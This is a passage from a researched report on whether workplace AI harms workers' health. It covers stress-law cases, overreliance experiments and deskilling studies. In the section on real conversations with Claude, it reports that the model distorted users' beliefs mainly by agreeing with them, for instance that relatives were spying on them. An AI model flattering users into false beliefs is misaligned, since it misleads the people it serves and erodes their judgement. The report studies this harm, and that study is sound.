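OSHRC concluded that repetitive work was a substantial contributing factor, which was enough even if there were other causes. It also found the harm serious because about half of the 68 employees could no longer do their regular jobs.

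Few studies of AI's psychological effects are likely to produce figures as clear as those from the factory. By one expert's calculation, women there developed carpal tunnel syndrome at 41 times the rate of women in the Minnesota study. Even if that study had underestimated the normal rate by a factor of three, the ratio would still be almost 14. In the earlier invented example, an AI tool raised complaints from 10 to 11 per 100 workers, a ratio of only 1.1. A small difference in age or home life between users and non-users could explain that increase.

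Another of the company's arguments would be stronger in a case about psychological harm. One of its experts, the rheumatologist Nortin Hadler, thought that talk of work injuries led people to report aches they would otherwise have coped with. Complaints did rise sharply after an awareness programme at the factory. OSHRC answered that no one had suggested the programme caused the carpal tunnel injuries. Investigators of emotional dependence would have to rely much more on self-reports, so they would find it harder to rule out the effect of publicity.

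The company's own documents helped prove that it recognised the hazard. Its parent company's ergonomist had warned managers in writing about harmful postures on the lines. The company objected that using such reports against employers would discourage them from investigating hazards. OSHRC replied that the reports were not the only evidence, since medical records and staff testimony also showed that the company knew. The company's concern is still reasonable, because a firm that tests whether its employees are losing skills by relying on an AI assistant may be creating evidence that could later be used against it.

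Despite proving the hazard, OSHA lost this part of the case because it could not show that further measures were feasible and would help. The company had already tried many changes, though there was testimony that it did so grudgingly. OSHA's experts suggested four more:

- Short pauses in the flow of biscuits would have left gaps in the oven, according to a manager, and the remaining biscuits would have burned.
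- Slower belts might have affected the quality of the biscuits, and the experts named no factory where the proposed method of slowing them had worked.
- Rotation to less repetitive jobs required such jobs to exist, and nobody identified any.
- Extra workers were perhaps feasible, but the studies OSHA cited did not show that adding people to an assembly line reduced injuries.

OSHRC accepted that an employer may have to try out and evaluate several measures without knowing the safe level in advance, but there must be some evidence that the measures work. In a case about deskilling, OSHA would therefore need evidence both that employees lose a skill and that a remedy, such as regular practice without AI, preserves it.

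### Stress assessment at the University of Birmingham

In Britain, employers' statutory safety duties cover psychological as well as physical harm, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains in *World Day for Safety and Health at Work 2026* (2026). These duties come from a 1974 statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, and from a set of 1999 rules, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations. Employers must assess the risk of work-related stress, and the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can enforce this duty even if no one has claimed compensation.

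On 11 December 2025, HSE notified the University of Birmingham that it was in material breach of the law. The law firm Weightmans reports that the breach was of the 1999 regulations and resulted from insufficient risk assessment and management. The local branch of the University and College Union, whose complaint had led to the inspection, published an account of the findings in Birmingham UCU's *HSE Confirms Material Breaches at U. of Birmingham Following Union Safety Concerns* (2025). It lists four failings:

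- The university did not follow its own stress policy. Its colleges and schools were not completing risk assessments, and nobody had assessed how to reduce excessive workloads.
- Its existing assessments were inadequate. It had concluded that stress was not a significant issue by looking at data in isolation and ignoring local incidents, and it had not involved staff in finding solutions.
- Its controls did not work. Academics routinely worked evenings and weekends despite guidance on working hours.
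- It did not monitor the problem. It had no system for reporting work-related stress, and it trained managers inconsistently.

The British Safety Council's *Mates in Mind warns HSE "stepping up" focus on stress following university* adds that the university's stress assessment was too generic and missed the roles at higher risk.

None of the four findings depends on a diagnosis or on proof that work had made a particular person ill. According to the union, the inspector wrote that the university "cannot demonstrate sufficient understanding of the risk" to its staff. Birmingham UCU's *Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspection* (2024) also quotes an earlier letter, in which an HSE inspector objected that almost all the university's measures, such as tracking why employees used the staff assistance programme, dealt with stress "once it has become a problem".

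But HSE did have warning signs. The union had raised concerns about workloads since 2022 and described some cases of chronic stress as harrowing. Excessive workload is also a long-established hazard. The case therefore does not show that HSE would act on a new and disputed hazard without complaints.

The consequences were mild. The university had to submit an action plan by 28 January 2026, complete the corrections by 30 September and pay for the inspection. Such enforcement has been rare. Times Higher Education's *UEL breached health and safety law over work-related stress* reports that the improvement notice HSE served on the University of East London over stress assessments in 2021 appeared to be only the second of its kind in higher education, after one in 2009. HSE can also prosecute, and Mondaq reports that it considers doing so if several employees are affected or there are wider failings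 in the organisation.

An inspector could take the same approach to AI. Kingsley Napley lists several AI-related risks that employers now face, including employees' fear of losing their jobs, loss of autonomy and the strain of working alongside technology or under its surveillance. The inspector could ask whether the employer had assessed the jobs it reorganised around an AI assistant, and whether employees had a way to report problems. The inspector would find it harder to treat the omission of deskilling from an assessment as a breach, because they would first have to explain how losing skills endangers anyone's health or safety.

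### Hatton v Sutherland and compensation

An employee who seeks damages in Britain faces a much harder test. In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), usually cited as *Hatton v Sutherland*, the England and Wales Court of Appeal reversed three of four awards of damages for psychiatric illness caused by stress at work. The four employees were two teachers, an administrative assistant and a factory worker.

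A court must first ask whether the employer could reasonably have foreseen "this kind of harm to this particular employee". The harm must be an injury to health attributable to work, and stress alone is not enough. An employer may usually assume that employees can withstand the normal pressures of the job, and has a duty to act only when the signs of impending harm are plain enough for any reasonable employer to notice. The court also rejected the idea that some occupations are intrinsically dangerous to mental health.

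Penelope Hatton, a French teacher, lost an award of about £91,000. She had been off work with depression but had told the school that the reason was her son's illness, and she had not mentioned seeing a stress counsellor. Her workload was normal for her job. Olwen Jones, the administrative assistant, kept her award of about £157,500. Her personnel officer had admitted that it was a gamble to expect one person to do the work of two or three, and Jones had sent a five-page complaint that listed her health among the problems.

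A claimant who proves that the illness was foreseeable must also identify what the employer should have done and show that the failure to do it contributed to the illness. An employer that offers confidential advice and access to counselling is unlikely to be in breach. Employment Law Worldview reports that the High Court applied the same approach in a 2015 case against the retailer B&Q. B&Q accepted that work had made a store manager ill, but this did not make it liable.

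A claim for a diffuse harm would almost certainly fail the *Hatton* test if the only evidence came from population studies. Even an excellent study showing that one in 100 users of a workplace chatbot develops depression would not let an employer identify which employee was at risk. Someone who hid a growing dependence on the chatbot would be in much the same position as Hatton. Overreliance and deskilling could support such a claim only if they led to a psychiatric illness.

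Later decisions loosened the test slightly. The House of Lords found in favour of the other teacher, Leon Barber, in 2004. In *Hartman v South Essex Mental Health and Community Care NHS Trust etc* (2005), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer may be liable without knowing that a particular employee is vulnerable, if it knew that certain stresses carried a risk of psychiatric injury and failed to take recommended precautions. Population studies could therefore help a claimant if they had led to specific recommendations that the employer knew of and ignored. But the Law Gazette's *Occupational stress* notes that the same judgment strongly reaffirmed the approach in *Hatton*.

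The Court of Appeal recognised that employees often hide stress because they fear for their jobs, but it declined to require all employers to have systems for detecting it. It thought that regulations should impose such duties if knowledge advanced far enough to justify them. The Birmingham notice shows this division of roles between courts and regulators, since HSE could demand better monitoring without identifying a victim.

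### How demanding should the standards be?

One argument for requiring strong evidence is that it limits agencies' power. In the Benzene decision, the Supreme Court feared that if any possible risk justified regulation, OSHA could control almost every industry, limited only by technical and economic feasibility. The same concern applies to AI, because nearly any useful tool might weaken some skill. Employers also need fair notice of what the law requires before they face penalties.

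False alarms also cost money and can harm workers. One of the commissioners in *Pepperidge Farm* warned that job rotation can itself injure workers who lack experience with the new task. The judges in *Hatton* feared that a low threshold would make employers reluctant to hire people with a history of mental illness, or lead them to ask employees intrusive questions about their health.

The main objection is that many people may be hurt before the evidence is good enough. In *Pepperidge Farm*, OSHA had to present the medical histories of 68 people, and the hearings took 62 days and filled more than 11,000 pages. The decision came nine years after the inspection, after the factory had closed. Another case, about nursing home employees injured while lifting patients, also took nine years, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Wins Appeal of Ergonomic Citation* (2000).

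A general standard might have spared OSHA from proving the same kind of harm factory by factory. In November 2000, OSHA (2000) issued one on ergonomics, noting that employers had reported 626,000 cases of muscle, nerve and joint disorders that led to lost working time in 1997. Congress annulled it in March 2001. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller explains that OSHA may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it. Dexter, a public affairs executive writing for the snack and bakery industry, called the standard expensive and based on "dubious science".

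Dexter's criticism is weak on causation, since OSHRC had examined a large body of research and concluded that repetitive work could contribute substantially to injury. It is stronger on remedies, for which OSHRC found little evidence. The fate of the standard also shows that Congress can reject a rule regardless of the scientific evidence.

Requiring proof is easier to justify before imposing a large penalty or a costly national standard than before imposing a duty to investigate. A stress assessment that finds nothing takes some of the employer's time, but if nobody has to look, a slow harm may go unnoticed until many people are ill. British law reflects this difference by requiring an assessment before anyone is injured and much stronger evidence for compensation. US federal law has no comparable general duty to assess psychological risks, so OSHA depends more on outside research and records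 of people already hurt.

Those records can be incomplete. Pepperidge Farm failed to record 102 of 537 injuries and illnesses. Its penalties were $289,603 for record-keeping violations and $20,000 for making employees lift excessive weights. Even accurate records would omit most of AI's gradual effects, because employers had to record a case only if it led to consequences such as medical treatment, lost workdays or restricted work.

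## Do people rely on AI answers more than they should?

Injury records would rarely reveal overreliance, so researchers run experiments, survey users and analyse conversations with chatbots. They have found that people often accept wrong answers and often reject correct ones, but they have found much less evidence that either habit damages users' health.

### How to measure overreliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the first as overreliance and the second as underreliance. People rely on AI appropriately if they can tell which advice is correct and follow only that advice.

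How often people use AI does not show either rate. In an invented example, three claims handlers each decide whether to pay or refuse 100 claims, and an AI assistant recommends the right decision for 90 of them.

| Handler | Recommendations accepted | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92 | 0 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 98 |
| Ben | 82 | 18 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 72 |
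| Carla | 100 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |

Ben follows the assistant least often but accepts all its errors, while Anna accepts only two. Carla also accepts every error, but the assistant still improves her work if she would have decided only 80 claims correctly on her own. Someone who accepts most of an assistant's wrong advice is therefore not checking it, but may still do better with AI than without it.

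A user who accepts an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it does not prove that the AI misled them. Some experiments therefore ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicts it, and how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only when the person and the AI first disagreed.

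These measures need questions with a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies have used multiple-choice decisions, which are unlike drafting a report. It proposes measuring how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestions. But a writer may copy a sentence after deciding it is good, so resemblance is weak evidence of misplaced trust.

### Experiments with wrong answers

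In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to an assistant that is often wrong. They ran three experiments using seven puzzles that invite a quick, wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, about a third of the 359 participants had no AI. The others consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

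Participants without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0 per cent when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Participants with AI also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent somewhat exaggerates how many people the assistant misled. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without AI failed more than half of the puzzles. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage. The results also allow a rough calculation of when the assistant would be worth having. If it is right in a share *a* of cases and people treat it as they did in the experiment, their average score in per cent is

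31.5 + 39.5*a*.

Using an assistant would raise the average score above the unaided 45.8 per cent if the assistant was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, the average score would rise to about 67 per cent. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

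In another of their experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not reliably change how selectively people followed the assistant. But in a combined analysis of all three experiments, time pressure made people less likely to replace wrong advice with a correct answer. They did so in 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, against 20.0 per cent in the control group, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the separate effect of each is unknown, and few office workers find out about their mistakes within seconds.

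*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), another series of five experiments, also found that rewards for accuracy help only in part. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident about them. Paying participants for accuracy made them ask the AI less often and admit ignorance somewhat more, but still far less than people without AI. At work, admitting ignorance often leads people to ask a colleague.

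People can also trust AI too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of cases. Participants accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice but also rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice. They correctly accepted or rejected the advice in 61.8 to 66.9 per cent of cases, depending on how the experimenters presented it, but would have been right in 75 per cent if they had accepted all of it.

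The same experiment casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard. One group saw only the AI's overall recommendation, while another also saw explanations and separate recommendations for each type of data. The second group accepted more of the correct advice (77.4 per cent against 67.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 per cent against 43.8), so the extra information made people more likely to accept the AI's advice without helping them judge whether it was correct.

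These experiments all measured behaviour, not harm to participants' health. They were also short and had low stakes, so they cannot show whether people who use the same assistant every day learn where it fails.

### What users report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at least once a week for office and other knowledge work (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). Nearly all used ChatGPT. The participants described 936 tasks from their own jobs and said they had thought critically in about 59 per cent of them, for example by refining their instructions to the AI or checking its output against other sources.

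People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it, with odds about 30 per cent higher for each extra point.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, their survey does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone may sensibly check less because the task is easy and the AI is good at easy tasks. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants confused less effort with less critical thinking. The survey relies on people's own accounts of how they work and did not test whether the AI's answers were right, so it does not show how often people accept errors.

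The study is more useful for explaining why people don't check. Forty-four participants mentioned a lack of time, and 58 described trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users likewise said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when they were confident in the AI. Some of this is a reasonable way to save effort, but a few users described approving an AI agent's commands without examining them.

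In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used any general-purpose chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four said they felt dependent on AI. These participants typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups.

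Participants associated dependence with constant use, wanting efficiency, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional matters to the chatbot. Some said their abilities were fading, which is a question for research on skills. Others described feeling inadequate. One participant knew they could learn without a chatbot but still felt almost helpless without one.

This is evidence of distress, which the experiments on wrong answers do not provide. But it is self-reported and comes from a single survey, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people feel inadequate or whether insecure people use chatbots more. Milton and colleagues also found that people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with statements from existing dependence scales, even "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The scales may not measure what these people experience, or the participants may use "dependent" for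 a habit that does not trouble them much. Either way, an employer could not treat a low score on one of these scales as proof that its staff were fine.

### Real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. Unlike surveys and experiments, this method does not depend on people who know they are taking part in research. The conversations took place from 12 to 19 December 2025, and about 60 per cent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other Claude models classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read private messages. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

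The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, meaning that someone holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, because they could seldom tell from a conversation what the user did next. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations.

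In some conversations, the users' own words suggested that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and sometimes they acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their values, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the classifier had only the user's account, and nobody could check what had happened.

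The patterns differ from those in the experiments. Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing with them, for instance that relatives were spying on them, than by inventing false information. A measure that counts only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed would miss this. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than usual, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they are relying on AI sensibly.

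The study has limited relevance to occupational health. Its data came from consumer accounts, and moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations on software development, compared with about 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to AI or losing a skill is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values. Someone who relied on AI for a correct tax calculation would not count as disempowered, even if they could no longer do it alone.

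### Do more accurate models reduce the problem?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may notice a smaller share of those that remain. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct and *q* the share of wrong answers that people accept. The number of accepted errors per 100 answers is then

100 × (1 − *a*) × *q*.

In an invented example, an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and its users miss half of its errors, so they accept 5 errors per 100 answers. A new version is right 98 per cent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and miss nine errors in ten, so they accept 1.8 errors per 100 answers. The greater accuracy reduces the number of errors users accept, even though they are much less likely to catch each one.

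Complacency cannot cancel out a large enough improvement in accuracy. If users already miss half of an assistant's errors and a new version makes fewer than half as many, they will accept fewer errors on the same tasks, even if they stop checking altogether. The total could still rise if people used the better assistant for many more tasks, and the harm could rise if they used it for more dangerous ones.

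Research on other kinds of automation supports the idea that rare errors are harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented findings that people watching for a signal detect it less reliably the rarer it is and the longer they watch. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that people will trust high-scoring AI too much and therefore overlook what it omits. Both papers apply older findings to AI, but neither tested people using AI models of different accuracy.

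The newer studies of AI users offer only indirect evidence on whether people catch fewer errors as AI becomes more accurate. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A model that made fewer obvious mistakes would give users fewer such reminders. But Shaw and Nave found that people's confidence did not fall significantly as they encountered more wrong answers, so errors may not teach people much unless someone points them out. Shaw and Nave varied whether each answer was right, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* kept the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent, so neither compared assistants with different accuracy rates. A direct test would give similar people assistants that were right, say, 80, 95 and 99 per cent of the time, and compare what share of the errors they caught.

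Accuracy alone does not determine how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's. An employer that switches to a slightly more accurate assistant therefore cannot assume that its staff will need less time to check the work.

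Evidence will probably continue to lag behind the models. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. The age of the AI tools matters for the survey by Lee and colleagues, because participants were judging the tools available at the time. It matters less for Shaw and Nave's experiments with GPT-4o, because the researchers planted the errors.

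### Is overreliance a health harm?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats overreliance as a problem of performance and safety rather than a harm to the user. It describes human-AI systems as most dangerous when people defer uncritically to incorrect output, because the human and the machine then fail together. It predicts a net gain in safety when AI advises people or audits their work, since the AI's errors are then largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. On this view, an employer should respond to overreliance with quality control.

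The evidence on users' feelings mostly supports this view. In the experiments, AI made people more confident. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, workers usually reported that thinking took less effort with AI. A person who trusts an assistant too much may feel relaxed, whereas established psychosocial hazards such as time pressure or bullying tend to be unpleasant from the start.

Responsibility without real control can itself cause strain. Lee and colleagues observe that workers remain accountable for the result even when AI produces most of it, and that their job shifts from doing the task to overseeing it. Some cannot oversee it properly. One participant's colleagues criticised a document that ChatGPT had helped to write, but the participant did not know how to improve it. A pharmacist double-checked a professional document written with ChatGPT because an error might have led to suspension.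 Employers also depend heavily on such oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 74 per cent of 86 AI agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation.

This reply has a strong basis in occupational health, which has long recognised the combination of high demands and little control as a hazard. The software used in the German brake factory's assessment flagged a similar combination as critical. A claims handler faces this hazard if she must approve 80 AI recommendations a day, has time to check only 20 and is responsible for all of them. She would face it even if the recommendations didn't come from AI.

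But the reply changes the hazard. The strain comes from the quota and the accountability, and it may be worst for someone who distrusts the assistant and knows they cannot check it. A colleague with the same quota who trusts the assistant blindly makes more mistakes but may feel less strain, at least until a mistake is discovered. Overreliance could be a way of coping with the strain. If so, training staff to be more sceptical without giving them more time might reduce errors but increase stress.

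None of the studies of AI users described here measured strain, sleep or illness among people responsible for checking AI output, so the claim that this work can harm their health remains a well-founded hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing employees who use the same assistant but differ in how much time they have to check it and whether they may overrule it. If those with less time and authority became more exhausted over the following year, checking AI output under those conditions would be a health hazard, even for employees who never accepted a wrong answer.

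## Does working with AI erode skills?

Checking an AI assistant's work takes some skill in that work, and using the assistant may weaken that skill. Experiments show that people who let AI do a task often learn less from the task and can do worse immediately after losing access to the AI. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already had, and longer studies mostly have not found such a loss.

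### Skill loss, failure to learn and temporary dips

Deskilling includes both losing an ability and never acquiring it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for experts who get worse, and calls a novice's failure to become skilled "never-skilling". People may also perform worse briefly after losing a tool, because they are out of practice or used to quick answers, and then recover. Each of these three effects needs a different kind of study.

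| Effect | Example | Study that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | An experienced claims handler can no longer judge difficult claims alone | Test experienced people without AI before and after months of using it, and test similar people who never used it at the same times |
| Failure to learn | A trainee never learns to judge such claims | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later |
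| Temporary dip | A handler does badly on the first day of an outage but recovers within a week | Test people as soon as they lose access and again after some unaided work, alongside a comparison group |

All three designs include a test without AI, because a result achieved with AI gives little evidence of what the person can do alone. The comparison group is just as important. Suppose claims handlers who use an AI assistant are tested without it, and the share of claims they judge correctly falls from 90 to 84 per cent over a year. Among handlers who never used it, the share falls from 90 to 87 per cent because the claims have become harder. The assistant's effect is then (84 − 90) − (87 − 90) = −3 percentage points. Without the second group, a researcher would attribute the full six-point fall to the assistant.

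A worker whose performance returns to its old level when the tool is gone has not lost a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research on consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not afterwards. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

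Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched the system on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

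The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

The study has no comparison group of clinics that did not introduce AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The centres became much busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

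Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. But patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of all patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

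Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, about 12 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The examinations done with AI are another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors achieved before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would explain both falls. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because it had made the doctors in those trials' control groups worse.

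Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. This lapse might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, but the study could not test this because the doctors kept switching between examinations with and without AI. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other parts of the examination. Three of the study's researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

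### Longer studies from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to the design needed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

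| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

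For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. It also had no separate group of doctors who never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

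*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered three years of colonoscopies at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The doctors' detection rate in unaided examinations did not decline, but they worked in both kinds of room, so the study could not compare them with doctors who never used AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in period, population and method to support definitive conclusions.

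The Polish result is therefore a reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but weak evidence that AI has already made them worse. All three studies concern a single kind of visual search, so they provide little evidence about skills such as drafting or legal analysis, where an assistant can do the whole task.

### Learning a programming library

The evidence that AI can prevent learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who uses it. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All of them could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

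The AI group scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the available marks, though the paper reports 17 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because participants without AI had more practice at it. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

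The way participants used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a great deal. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so people who would have learned more anyway may simply have asked better questions.

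The experiment shows that AI users learned less in one session, but not that they will remain worse programmers. The quiz came right after the tasks, and no participant's job depended on learning Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were new to Trio but not to programming. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which can do a task with less human involvement than a chat assistant.

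Testing people without AI was also difficult. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway, and the researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record participants' screens. An employer that tests its staff's unaided skills may have the same problem.

### Mathematics lessons with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the classes of nearly 1,000 students to one of three ways of practising mathematics. One group had only their books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat assistant similar to ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with safeguards. Its instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes,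 and told it to give hints rather than answers. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without aids.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher | No significant difference |

The 5.4-point loss is 17 per cent of the average exam score without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause was students using GPT Base as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers tested GPT Base with that message, it answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so its errors might also have misled students.

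GPT Tutor avoided the loss but did not improve exam results, despite its large effect on practice scores. The trial cannot separate the effect of the hints from that of the correct solutions, because GPT Tutor had both. The results also have limited relevance to work, because the exam directly followed the practice and teenagers in a classroom have different reasons to learn than employees do. Still, an employer could copy the safeguard by giving trainees an assistant that offers hints before answers.

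Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Surveying employees about whether AI is eroding their skills may therefore miss the problem.

### When AI helps people learn

AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it than the other students, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information.

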